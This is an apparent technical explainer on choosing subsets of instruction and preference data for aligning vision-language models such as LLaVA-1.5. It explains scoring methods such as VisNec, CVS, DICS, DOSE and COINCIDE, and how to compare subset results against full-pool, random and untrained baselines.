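# Choosing a subset of multimodal alignment data and measuring whether it helps

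## What is filtered and what a claimed gain compares

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers align such a model by training it further, so that its answers do what the user asked and match what the picture shows. They use instruction data, which pairs an image and a request with a good answer, and preference data, which gives two answers to the same request and marks one as better. Collections of both kinds contain hundreds of thousands of examples, and some contain millions. Many researchers now look for a subset that trains a model at least as well as the whole collection. The whole collection is called the pool, the size of the subset is the budget, and the procedure that picks the subset is the selector.

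### The model and its training data

Much of the selection literature uses LLaVA, a design introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). An image encoder (CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions) turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projector, which was a single matrix in the first version, converts each of these into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. The language model reads the converted vectors alongside the request and writes its answer. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, the version most relevant here, which replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and fed the encoder larger images.

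Training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, on roughly 600,000 captioned images. The second, visual instruction tuning, trains the projector and the language model on instruction data while the encoder stays frozen. Selectors for instruction data choose examples for this second stage, so the "untrained" model in a selection study is usually a checkpoint with a trained projector but no visual instruction tuning.

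The design is no longer new. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes it as "late fusion" and distinguishes it from models such as Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5, which tie image features more closely into the main network. The main experiments in two selection papers discussed below, *ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) and *Data Selection for Fine-Tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* (Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. It is unclear whether their results carry over to current designs.

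An instruction example is a triple of image, instruction and answer. One from the original LLaVA data has a photograph of people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage. The instruction is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and the answer begins "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)". Training on $N$ such triples minimizes the supervised loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\log p_\phi\left(y^i_j \mid v^i, t^i, y^i_{<j}\right)$$

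Here $v^i$ is the image in example $i$, $t^i$ is the instruction, and $y^i_j$ is the $j$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. The answer tokens before it are $y^i_{<j}$, the trainable weights are $\phi$, and $p_\phi$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the written answer. Only answer tokens count towards the loss, so the image and instruction matter only as far as they help predict the answer. If the answer is easy to guess from the instruction alone, the loss can fall without the model using the image.

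A preference pair consists of a prompt, which includes the image, and two answers. Take an invented one: the photograph shows a clock tower at 11:20, the prompt asks for a description, the chosen answer includes "the clock reads around 11:20", and the rejected answer is the same except that its clock reads around 4:00. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on such pairs without first fitting a separate model to score answers. In the notation of Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Align Anything*, with the sign turned so that lower is better, the loss on one pair is

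$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

with $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the starting model counts.

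Before the first update, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can also fall while both answers become less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The loss also has no term for whether the label is right, so a pair with its answers swapped trains the model just as strongly toward the worse answer.

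### The pools that recur

LLaVA-665K is the instruction mixture behind LLaVA-1.5. Its largest part is the 158,000 examples of the original LLaVA data, and most of the rest comes from academic datasets of questions about images, text in images and marked regions. It also includes 40,000 text-only conversations from ShareGPT. Liu and colleagues merged all questions about the same image from a question-answering dataset into one conversation, so a selector that drops one example may drop several questions. They also repeated each question from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset, once per answer option to make up for a shortage of multiple-choice data, and a tool that removes duplicates would undo this.

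Vision-Flan exists in two sizes. The full set has 1,664,261 examples from 187 tasks (Xu, Feng and colleagues, *Vision-Flan*, 2024). People wrote the instructions, and the answers come from existing academic datasets. Selection studies use a smaller version of 186,000 examples, which Naharas and colleagues describe as 191 tasks with about 1,000 examples each. The answers tend to be short, such as "Yes" to a radiology question about whether the patient has a central line in place.

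Align-Anything is a preference dataset covering text, images, audio and video. About 40,000 of its pairs have an image and text as input and text as output. The answers come from 27 models, and both people and commercial models graded them on several criteria. Ji and colleagues had ten annotators compare 100 pairs of each type. Agreement was 73.2% on text-only pairs and only 62.5% on pairs with an image, where choosing at random would give about 50%. A selector that looks for "mislabelled" pairs in this pool therefore has to work on pairs whose labels people often disagree about.

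The fourth pool, RLAIF-V (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), targets hallucination, meaning statements in an answer that the image does not support. The researchers sample several answers to the same prompt from one model, so that the answers differ little in style. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims, and a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?". The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen one. The researchers keep at most two randomly picked pairs per prompt and drop pairs to even out the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. A selector applied to this pool therefore works on data that has already been filtered. Evaluators judged the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one in 96.7% of pairs. This figure includes ties, so it is more lenient than the Align-Anything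 figure.

### Why anyone filters

The most obvious reason to train on a subset is to save compute, though the saving is modest for older pools. Instruction tuning for LLaVA-1.5 took about 20 hours on eight A100 processors. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes an instruction set of 22 million examples, 33 times the size of LLaVA-665K, which would take about four weeks on the same machine at the same rate per example. Selection also takes compute. Naharas and colleagues discard half of LLaVA-665K, but their method first trains a smaller model on the whole pool, so total time falls only to 0.84 of a full run. Other selection methods use more compute than they save on a single run, and are worthwhile only if people reuse the subset. Wu and colleagues make that argument for their method, which computes a gradient (the direction in which an example pushes the weights) for every example in the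 pool.

Any saving depends on redundancy in the data. Naharas and colleagues call two examples redundant if their gradients push the weights in nearly the same direction throughout training. The LLaVA-1.5 paper has simpler evidence of redundancy. Liu and colleagues discarded a random half of the mixture and kept more than 98% of full-data performance, with no drop on MMBench, ScienceQA or POPE. A selection method that keeps 98% with half of this mixture has so far only matched random selection.

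Some examples may teach the wrong thing. GPT-4 wrote the original LLaVA answers from captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, without access to the images, so any detail beyond those was a guess. Xu and colleagues found that more GPT-4-written data brought hallucination and bias into their models, while 1,000 examples were enough to give answers the style people prefer. Other examples are correct but do little to teach the model to use the image. Wu and colleagues' selector ranked "Is the door open?", with the answer "Yes", and "Is the woman pretty?", which has no objective answer, among the lowest.

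It is less clear how much harm such examples do. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiments, hallucination dropped markedly when the researchers raised the image resolution. They took this as a sign that a model can tolerate a few errors in its data as long as it can make out the details that the answers mention. If so, some of these examples are harmful only to a model whose image resolution is too low, and a subset chosen for one model could be wrong for another.

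### Four runs and three measures

A claim that filtering worked can draw on four scores from the same test. All of them should come from the same starting model, and the three trained models should share one recipe:

- the untrained model, $U$;
- the model trained on the full pool, $F$;
- the model trained on a random subset, $R$;
- the model trained on the selected subset, $S$, of the same size as the random one.

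Papers most often report relative performance, $S/F$ as a percentage. The share of the gain recovered, $(S-U)/(F-U)$, is the fraction of the full pool's improvement that the subset achieves. The margin over random, $S-R$ in points, isolates what the selector adds beyond the choice of a budget.

Here is an invented example, on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

| Run (invented scores) | Score | Relative performance | Share of the gain recovered | Margin over random |
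|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 90.9% | 0% | −4 |
| Random subset | 64 | 97.0% | 67% | 0 |
| Selected subset | 65 | 98.5% | 83% | +1 |
| Full pool | 66 | 100% | 100% | +2 |

The selected subset "retains 98.5% of full performance", recovers 83% of the gain from training on the full pool, and beats a random draw by one point. All three statements are true, but the first sounds the most impressive, mainly because a model with no training on the pool already scores 90.9% on that measure.

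Real preference data can give more extreme results. Ji and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, and its score on MIA-Bench, a test of instructions with several parts, rose from 70.34 to 70.72. The model before DPO therefore has a relative performance of 99.5%. On another test, LLaVA-Bench, DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 90.03 to 88.20, so the model before DPO has a relative performance of 102%. These runs were baselines for Ji and colleagues' own method, and a better-tuned DPO run might have gained more. But when full-data training changes the score this little or lowers it, relative performance is almost useless for judging a subset. The share of the gain recovered doesn't help either. With a full-data gain of 0.38 points, a change of 0.38 in the subset's score moves the share by 100 percentage points, and with a negative gain the share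 is meaningless. In such cases, it is more accurate to report that the full pool barely improved the score or made it worse.

Dividing a subset's score by the full-data score can also mislead when the score is an error rate, because a higher rate is worse. On Object HalBench, RLAIF-V training cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions with a hallucinated object from 54.5% to 10.5%. If training on a subset cut it only to 12%, the ratio would be 114%, even though the subset did worse. Using the share of descriptions without a hallucinated object instead gives 88.0% for the subset and 89.5% for the full data, a ratio of 98.3%.

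Papers often omit one of the four runs. On GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, Wu and colleagues report 63.0 for all of LLaVA-665K, 58.9 for a random fifth and 60.7 for their selected fifth. The selected fifth therefore has a relative performance of 96.3% and a margin over random of 1.8 points. Their main tables don't include an untrained run, so readers can't use them to calculate what share of the gain the subset recovered.

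### "As good with less" and "better than all of it"

Papers on data selection make two claims that are easily confused. The weaker one is that a model trained on a subset performs about as well as one trained on the full pool. Wu and colleagues report 98.6% of full performance from a fifth of LLaVA-665K, averaged over ten benchmarks, against 95.8% for a random fifth. Naharas and colleagues report parity from half of that pool and from 15% of the smaller Vision-Flan. Such results show only that the discarded examples were unnecessary. To support even this claim, training on the full pool must clearly improve on the untrained model, or there is no gain to match. A random subset of the same size must also fall short of full performance, or the result can't be attributed to the selection method.

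The stronger claim is that the subset beats the full pool. Wu and colleagues report more than 102% of full-data performance with 60% of the data, and hypothesize that their selector removed noisy or harmful examples. That may be right, but the gain could also come from chance differences between training runs. Fewer updates could also explain it, since one pass over a smaller set leaves the model closer to where it started. If full training lowered a score, as DPO did on LLaVA-Bench, almost any subset might look like an improvement.

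Random subsets sometimes beat the full data. In the same paper, a random fifth of LLaVA-665K scores 1483.0 on MME, a test of perception, while the full pool scores 1476.9. On VizWiz, which collects questions from blind users, the selected fifth of Cambrian-7M (seven million examples) scores 60.7, which is higher than the full pool's 58.4 but lower than a random fifth's 61.9.

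## Scoring instruction examples one at a time

The simplest selectors score each example and keep those with the best scores. Each score depends only on the example and the model that computes it, so scoring is easy to parallelize and the compute required grows in proportion to the size of the pool. Older scores mostly measure how well the text matches the picture or how hard the answer is to predict. Most recent ones measure how much a model's prediction changes when part of the example is hidden.

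### Scores from 2021 to 2024

CLIP-Score (2021) started as a way to grade image captions. It is the cosine similarity between the output vectors of CLIP's image encoder and text encoder, which is higher when the vectors point in similar directions. Computing it takes one pass through a network much smaller than a vision-language model. *DICS* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP-Score as a baseline, keeping the examples whose question best matches the image. This version ignores the answer, so a wrong answer can't lower the score. Including the answer would probably help only a little, since "the bus is red" and "the bus is blue" both fit a photograph of a bus. The score can also be high for questions that can be answered without the image, such as "What colour is the snow?" paired with a photograph of a snowy street.

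Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Researchers used it in 2023 to prune pretraining text for language models. Hong and colleagues keep examples in the middle of the range, because a very high value can mean the text is garbled and a very low one can mean the model already predicts it well. Scoring each example takes one forward pass, which is a run of the model without updating its weights. Perplexity misses fluent false answers, because a false sentence can be about as predictable as a true one.

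EL2N (2021), short for "error L2-norm", comes from image classification. It is the length of the error vector, $\lVert p - y\rVert_2$, where $p$ holds the model's predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for everything else. The score is computed early in training, so scoring the pool requires a short training run first. Keeping the examples with large errors favours informative examples, but it also favours mislabelled ones, because a good model's predictions differ from the wrong label.

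Instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, is a score for text-only instruction data. Hong and colleagues describe it as comparing the loss on the answer with and without the instruction. *VisNec* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the loss on the answer given only text. Either version takes only one or two forward passes and doesn't use the image. IFD can't distinguish an answer that needs the image from one that is ambiguous or wrong, because both can be hard to predict from text.

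Self-Filter (2024) is the only one of the five designed for visual instruction data. It uses the vision-language model itself to estimate each example's complexity from several scores. Dong and colleagues measured 73.5 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to select from LLaVA-665K, compared with 76.0 to train on the whole pool. Training on the selected 15% takes another 11, so the total is longer than a full run. Like EL2N, Self-Filter can also favour mislabelled examples, because they can look complex.

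### VisNec: what the image adds

Dong and colleagues' score, VisNec (short for "visual necessity"), is the loss on the answer without the image minus the loss with it:

$$S_{\text{VisNec}}(v,t,y) = \mathcal{L}(y \mid t) - \mathcal{L}(y \mid v,t)$$

For the first term, the researchers replace the image tokens with padding and set their attention mask to zero, so that no visual information reaches the answer. They change nothing else. A clearly positive score means the image makes the written answer easier to predict. A score near zero means the model predicts it about as well without the image, and a negative score means the image makes it harder to predict.

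Take three invented examples whose answers are one token long.

| Image, question and written answer | Loss without image | Loss with image | VisNec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy street: "What colour is the snow?" "White" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Kitchen: "Is this indoors or outdoors?" "Outdoors" | 0.90 | 3.10 | −2.20 |
| Bus: "What number is on the bus?" "47" | 4.00 | 0.60 | 3.40 |

A loss of 4.00 corresponds to a probability of about 2%, and a loss of 0.60 to about 55%, so the picture of the bus makes "47" about 30 times more likely. In the kitchen example, the picture lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 41% to under 5%.

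VisNec then discards every example with a score of zero or less, including the kitchen example. It ranks the rest within groups of similar questions and keeps the top of each group. If these examples are in one group and the budget allows only one, VisNec keeps the bus example. The snow question scores above zero, so VisNec would keep it with a larger budget. One of Dong and colleagues' real cases is similar: a conversation with questions such as "Is the cow's horn large or small?" scores 0.21, which counts as redundant but is still above zero.

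The table also shows why the difference works better than either loss alone. Ranking by the loss with the image would put the wrong kitchen answer first, because it has the highest value in that column. In Dong and colleagues' test, selecting by this loss gave 94.0% of full-data performance, slightly worse than a random subset at 94.2%. Selecting by the loss without the image gave 95.6%, and selecting by the difference gave 100.2%.

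VisNec catches wrong answers only if the picture makes them less likely. Suppose the bus is number 47 but the annotator wrote "41". The model's loss on "41" might be 4.00 without the image and 2.50 with it, because the picture shows a two-digit number that begins with 4. The wrong answer then scores 1.50, well above the correct answer about snow. Conversely, if the number is too small for the model to read, the correct answer may score close to zero, and the selector then drops an example that a model able to read smaller text could learn from.

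The cut at zero has another problem. Models don't normally see padding in place of an image, and this unfamiliar input may raise the loss by itself. Dong and colleagues argue that such a bias cancels out because they only compare examples within a group. That is reasonable for the ranking, but the bias can still change which examples score above zero. If padding adds 0.3 to every loss in the first column, an example that should score −0.2 scores 0.1 and stays in. Text-only examples have no image to hide, so both losses are the same and the score is exactly zero. Applied as written, the rule would remove all 40,000 text-only conversations in LLaVA-665K.

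Two forward passes per example over LLaVA-665K took 12 GPU-hours on H100 processors, and training on the selected 15% took another 11. The total was 23 GPU-hours, compared with 76 for the full pool. It is unclear whether each loss is a sum or an average over the answer tokens, because the paper's formula shows a sum but its text describes an average. A sum would tend to give long answers larger scores.

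### CVS: what the question adds

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Question Really Matter?*, hide the question instead of the image. Their method, Conditional Verdict Shift or CVS, gives a frozen vision-language model an image and an answer and has it judge, with "Yes" or "No", whether the answer is valid. It does this once with the question $Q$ and once without it, and computes two shifts:

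$$\text{CVS}_{\text{Yes}} = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid I,Q,A)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid I,A)}, \qquad \text{CVS}_{\text{No}} = \log\frac{P(\text{No}\mid I,Q,A)}{P(\text{No}\mid I,A)}$$

An example passes if the question makes the model more inclined to accept the answer ($\text{CVS}_{\text{Yes}} > 0$) and less inclined to reject it ($\text{CVS}_{\text{No}} < 0$). About 60% of examples pass. Neither condition implies the other, because the model can put some probability on words other than "Yes" and "No", and Sun and colleagues don't rescale those two probabilities to add up to 1. In their test at a 10% budget, the first condition alone gave 100.6% of full-data performance, the second alone 101.9%, and both together 103.5%.

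Among the examples that pass, CVS prefers those with the *lowest* positive $\text{CVS}_{\text{Yes}}$. Sun and colleagues reason that a large shift marks an easy example, often one that the model can settle from language alone, while a small shift marks an example near the model's decision boundary. The formula doesn't quite support this, because a shift can also be small when the model can judge the answer without the question. If the answer is just "Yes" and the question is "Is the shop open?", the model has little to judge until it sees the question, so its acceptance might rise from 0.30 to 0.90, a shift of 1.10. If the answer is "The dog is a terrier", the model can check it against the picture without any question, so acceptance might rise only from 0.80 to 0.88, a shift of 0.10. CVS prefers the second example, although the model was never close to undecided about it. One of the paper's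 own low-scoring examples has such an answer, "The dog breed is a curly-coated retriever."

So the ranking may favour answers that describe the picture in full, which is different from needing the question. It still works better than the reverse ranking. With 10% of Vision-Flan, the examples with the lowest passing scores gave 103.5%, those with the highest gave 89.1% and a random subset gave 95.3%. At 15%, the examples with the highest scores gave 96.0%, slightly better than random at 93.8%, so large shifts are not always harmful.

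CVS never hides the image, so it doesn't directly test whether an example needs one. It also misses any wrong answer that the frozen model rates as correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a biased or badly calibrated judge would weaken the method. Scoring 100,000 examples from The Cauldron, a collection of 50 vision-language datasets, took 10.5 GPU-hours and required no training.

### DICS: consistency in two directions

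Hong and colleagues combine a test of the image with a test of the answer. The first part, visual information consistency, is close to VisNec with an exponential around it:

$$\text{VIC} = \exp\big(\mathcal{L}_w(y \mid x) - \mathcal{L}_w(y \mid x, I)\big)$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $I$ the image and $y$ the answer. A neutral example scores 1 instead of 0. The subscript $w$ stands for a weighted average over tokens: nouns, verbs, numbers and other content words count fully, while words such as "the" and "of" count one tenth.

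The second part, response information consistency, runs the prediction backwards. The model sees the image and has to guess the question, first without the answer and then with it:

$$\text{RIC} = \exp\big(\mathcal{L}_w(x \mid I) - \mathcal{L}_w(x \mid y, I)\big)$$

A vague answer such as "This is an image" barely narrows down the question, so it scores low. The final score is the smaller of VIC and RIC, so an example needs to do well on both. Adding or multiplying them lets a high value on one offset a low value on the other, and both alternatives did worse in the researchers' tests. RIC adds little to VIC, though. With a quarter of LLaVA-665K, VIC alone reached 101.0% of full-data performance, RIC alone reached 97.6%, and the minimum of the two reached 101.4%.

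For budgets under half the pool, the selector first takes twice as many examples as it needs from the top of the ranking. It then repeatedly picks the one that is farthest, in the model's feature space, from those already chosen.

Hong and colleagues also tested which bad examples their scores detect. They took 1,000 examples from LLaVA-665K and made three damaged versions of each. When they swapped in an unrelated image, VIC fell for 89% of examples. When a strong model rewrote the answer to include false statements, VIC fell for 78%. A randomly chosen intact example outscored a randomly chosen falsified one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Generic or irrelevant answers lowered RIC for 76% of examples.

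The falsified answers had a typical VIC of 1.135, above the neutral value of 1. The image still made most of them easier to predict, probably because much of each answer remained true. On VisNec's scale this would be a small positive score, so a cutoff at zero would keep the typical falsified answer. RIC is unlikely to catch these answers, because "the bus is blue" suggests a question about the colour of the bus even when it is false.

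Human ratings show a similar pattern. Annotators graded 750 examples from 1 to 5, and the average grade rose from 2.58 in the low-scoring group to 3.17 in the high-scoring one. The rank correlation between scores and grades was 0.27, so the score is related to quality but predicts it poorly for any single example.

Text-only examples get a fixed score of 1. The median score in the researchers' middle group was 1.28, so if their three groups are equal thirds of the pool, text-only examples fall in the lower half and a 25% subset contains none of them.

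DICS saves little time because it needs a brief warm-up on 5% of the data and then several passes per example. On eight A100 processors, selecting from LLaVA-665K took 12 hours and training on the chosen quarter took 2 hours, compared with 15 hours for training on the full pool.

### DOSE and model judges: scoring the text and the match separately

*DOSE* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scores each example using two models that have not trained on the pool. Vicuna-7B, a language model, is given the question and answer without the image and asked whether they contain useful training signal. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the text-quality score. The second score is CLIP-Score.

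DOSE does not simply keep the top of either ranking. It draws examples at random, with a higher chance for higher scores. For each score, let $\mu_p$ be the peak of the distribution over the pool, $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and $\mu_q$ the midpoint between that peak and the highest score. The weight of an example with score $x_i$ is the ratio of two bell curves:

$$w_i = \frac{\mathcal{N}(x_i;\,\mu_q,\sigma)}{\mathcal{N}(x_i;\,\mu_p,\sigma)} \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_q-\mu_p)\,x_i}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

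(The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) The right-hand side follows because both curves have the same width, so the squared terms in $x_i$ cancel. The weight therefore rises exponentially with the score, but a low-scoring example can still be selected.

The method makes one weighted draw by text quality and another by CLIP-Score, and keeps the examples that appear in both. Wu, Zhong and colleagues describe this as sampling from the joint distribution of the two scores, though each draw uses only one of them. The overlap is smaller than either draw. If the scores were unrelated and the weights equal, each draw would have to take about 45% of the pool for the overlap to contain 20% of it.

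Scoring each example takes one pass through a 7-billion-parameter language model and one through CLIP. The main weakness is again that the scores can miss false answers. Wu, Zhong and colleagues illustrate their prompt with a question about the colours of a bus and the answer "white and red". If the bus were green, the text-quality score would be the same, because Vicuna doesn't receive the image, and CLIP-Score may barely change.

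A related approach has a language model rate each example on a scale. *Better Reasoning with Less Data* (Xu, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) combines ratings from 0 to 5 for the image, the text and the match between them, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The model that rates the match reads captions written by a smaller vision-language model, so it can miss whatever the captions leave out. The ratings are also coarse. About two thirds of the scored examples, some 302,000, have an overall score of 4, and about 52,000 have a 5. The paper's method keeps the top 10%, which mostly avoids the problem, but keeping 25% would require another rule for choosing among the examples that scored 4.

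### The headline results

Each figure below comes from the paper that introduced the method. The last two columns give average relative performance.

| Method | Pool | Budget | Model | Benchmarks | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisNec | LLaVA-665K | 15% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 | 100.2% | 94.2% |
| VisNec | Vision-Flan (186K) | 15% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 | 115.8% | 96.7% |
| CVS | Vision-Flan (186K) | 10% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12 | 103.5% | 95.3% |
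| CVS | Vision-Flan (186K) | 15% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12 | 104.8% | 93.8% |
| DICS | LLaVA-665K | 25% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12 | 101.4% | 96.7% |
| DICS | DICS-6M (6 million) | 25% | InternVL3-8B | 12 | 101.5% | not reported |
| DOSE | LLaVA-665K | 20% | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9 | 96.0% | 94.5% |

(The CVS tables have 13 scores, because they list the English and Chinese versions of MMBench separately. The other papers count these as two benchmarks.)

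On LLaVA-665K, VisNec roughly matches full training. With 15% of the pool, it reached 100.2% of full-training performance, but that 0.2-point margin is smaller than the 1.3-point spread Dong and colleagues saw when they changed the number of question groups. It reached 99.1% with 5% of the pool and 99.2% with 20%, so the peak at 15% may be chance. Its 6-point lead over random selection is more substantial.

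The 115.8% on Vision-Flan is harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues conclude that much of the pool is harmful. Part of the gain may come just from training on less of it, since the random subset scored 62.1 on ScienceQA and the full pool scored 55.6. VisNec's subset scored 74.5. But DICS, whose main component is nearly the same score, reached only 99.9% with a quarter of the same pool. The two papers use different budgets and benchmarks, which could explain some of the difference, but probably not all 16 points.

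Sun and colleagues' gains of 3.5% and 4.8% over full data depend heavily on the judge, which was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With the 3-billion-parameter version as judge, the 10% subset's score fell from 103.5% to 96.2% of full-data performance. With InternVL3-8B, a similar-sized model from another family, it was 96.7%. Both are only slightly better than random. Changing the wording of the prompt mattered much less, with results between 103.0% and 104.5%. The model being trained also matters. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, CVS and random selection tied at 92.3% with a 10% budget. On a 100,000-example sample of The Cauldron, CVS stayed below full-data performance at every budget up to 50%. It matched random selection at 10%, was about a point worse at 20%, and was less than a point better at 30% and 50%.

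The evidence for DICS on LLaVA-665K is firmer in one respect, because Hong and colleagues ran the main comparison five times. The average scores varied by at most 0.13 points, while DICS led the full pool by about 0.7 points. Its lead over the random subset is less certain, because the paper gives that subset 96.7% in one table and 97.7% in another. The two figures differ only because of the score on AI2D, a test on science diagrams.

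On the six-million-example pool, DICS scored 99.3% with 15% of the data, 101.5% with 25%, 100.3% with 50% and 103.1% with 85%. There was no random subset for comparison, so the selector's contribution is unknown. The full pool is also not a very demanding standard, since the official InternVL3-8B-Instruct, whose developers trained it on 21.7 million examples, scored 109.1% on the same scale.

DOSE has the smallest margin over random selection, 1.5 points, and doesn't match training on the full pool on these general benchmarks. But Wu, Zhong and colleagues report beating full-data training on mathematics with a 20% subset.

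Some of the methods also work on newer models. Dong and colleagues applied VisNec to three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Training on 15% of LLaVA-665K gave 102.4% to 104.0% of full-data performance, compared with 97.9% to 98.8% for random subsets. They don't report the models' scores before this training, so the share of the full-data gain that the subsets recovered is unknown.

### Why top-ranked examples can be near-duplicates

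A ranking treats the value of a subset as the sum of the values of its members. Sun and colleagues write the general problem this way:

$$\max_{m}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,\mathcal{V}(s_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \le K, \qquad m_i\in\{0,1\}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the selector keeps example $s_i$, $\mathcal{V}$ is the score and $K$ is the budget. The solution is to take the $K$ highest scores. Nothing in the sum changes if two of the chosen examples are copies of each other. Copies get the same score, so unless the cut falls between them, the selector keeps both or drops both. In training, however, the second copy usually teaches less than the first, because the model has already moved towards that answer.

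The same thing happens with examples that share a template, which are harder to remove than exact copies. The bus example scored 3.40 because nobody can guess a bus number. If the pool has 5,000 questions about bus numbers, nearly all will score high for the same reason, and they could take up much of a small subset. Dong and colleagues' real high-scoring example, at 3.47, contains requests to describe image regions given by coordinates. Such requests are almost impossible to answer without the image, whatever the region contains, so ranking by VisNec alone would favour the whole task. The researchers also warn that geometry problems score higher than questions about text in images.

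Taking the top 15% of LLaVA-665K by VisNec score alone gave 97.0% of full-data performance, compared with 100.2% when ranking within question groups. The difference was smaller for DICS, where simply taking the top quarter gave 100.4% and spreading the choice over the top half gave 101.4%. DOSE's random draws can still pick many near-duplicates, because near-duplicates have nearly the same weight and a large set of them takes a large share of the draw.

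CVS has no step to keep the examples it selects from being too similar. Sun and colleagues blame the resulting repetition for its weaker results on The Cauldron, where many of the instructions came from templates or rules. At budgets of 30% and 50%, some methods that group similar examples did slightly better than CVS on that dataset.

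## Choosing a subset that covers the pool

Ranking examples one at a time can fill a subset with near-copies, so other selectors compare examples with one another before choosing. They treat an example as redundant if the subset already has one that would teach the model nearly the same thing. They aim to cover the pool, which means including something similar to every kind of example in it. Clustering methods sort the pool into groups and draw from each. Subspace methods choose examples that account for the main ways the pool varies. Influence methods estimate which examples help on chosen target tasks, so their subsets cover those tasks but not necessarily the pool.

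### Six examples, two subsets

Take six invented examples in two clusters, with a score such as VisNec for each.

| Question and answer | Cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "What number is on the bus?" "47" | Reading numbers | 3.4 |
| "What number is on the bus?" "12" | Reading numbers | 3.3 |
| "What number is on the tram?" "9" | Reading numbers | 3.1 |
| "What number is on the taxi?" "88" | Reading numbers | 3.0 |
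| "Is the cup left of the plate?" "Yes" | Position | 0.7 |
| "Is the dog behind the fence?" "No" | Position | 0.6 |

With a budget of two examples, top-k scoring keeps the two buses. Balanced sampling keeps one example from each cluster, so it keeps bus 47 and the cup if it picks the best-scoring example in each. With a budget of four, top-k scoring still keeps no questions about position, while balanced sampling keeps two examples from each cluster.

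Balanced sampling also changes the mix of questions. Position questions make up a third of this pool but half of the balanced subset, whereas a random draw would keep them at a third on average. The change helps if the pool has more number-reading questions than the model needs. It does harm if the small cluster consists of broken examples, because they then make up half the subset. Balanced sampling also doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so if the dog is behind the fence, the wrong answer still gets in with a budget of four.

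### COINCIDE: clusters of activations

Lee, Li and Hwang (2024) introduced the clustering method COINCIDE in *Concept-skill Transferability-based Data Selection for Large Vision-Language Models*. They run each example through TinyLLaVA-2B, a two-billion-parameter vision-language model that has already trained on the pool. They average the activations at five layers, separately for image and text tokens, and join the ten averages into one vector that represents the example. K-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and then moves the centres, sorts the pool into about 10,000 clusters, with an average of 66 or 67 examples each for LLaVA-665K. Lee and colleagues inspected the clusters and found that they roughly match combinations of a subject and a skill, such as reading text on street signs.

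The number of examples drawn from cluster $i$ is proportional to

$$P_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau D_i}\right)$$

where $S_i$ is the average cosine similarity between the cluster's centre and the other centres, $D_i$ is the density (how close together the cluster's examples are), and $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose two clusters both have $S = 0.6$, but one has a density of 0.8 and the other 0.6. With $\tau = 0.5$, the looser cluster gets about 1.65 times as many places. The size of the cluster doesn't enter the formula.

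The density term reduces redundancy. The similarity term is a proxy for transferability, or how much training on one cluster helps with another. To test this, the researchers trained one model on equal numbers of examples from a source cluster and a target cluster, trained another on the target examples alone, and compared their losses on unseen target examples. Across 50 source clusters, the average benefit correlated with $S_i$ at 0.66 to 0.72. This supports using similarity in place of these training runs to save compute, at least for ranking clusters.

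Favouring clusters that resemble many others reduces coverage, since it takes the fewest examples from the most unusual clusters. But with a fifth of LLaVA-665K, drawing equally from every cluster gave only 94.4% of full-data performance, less than the 95.8% from a random subset. Adding only the density term gave 94.7%, adding only the similarity term gave 95.9%, and adding both gave 97.4%. Within each cluster, COINCIDE picks examples whose distribution resembles that of the whole cluster, but random picks did just as well at this budget (97.5%).

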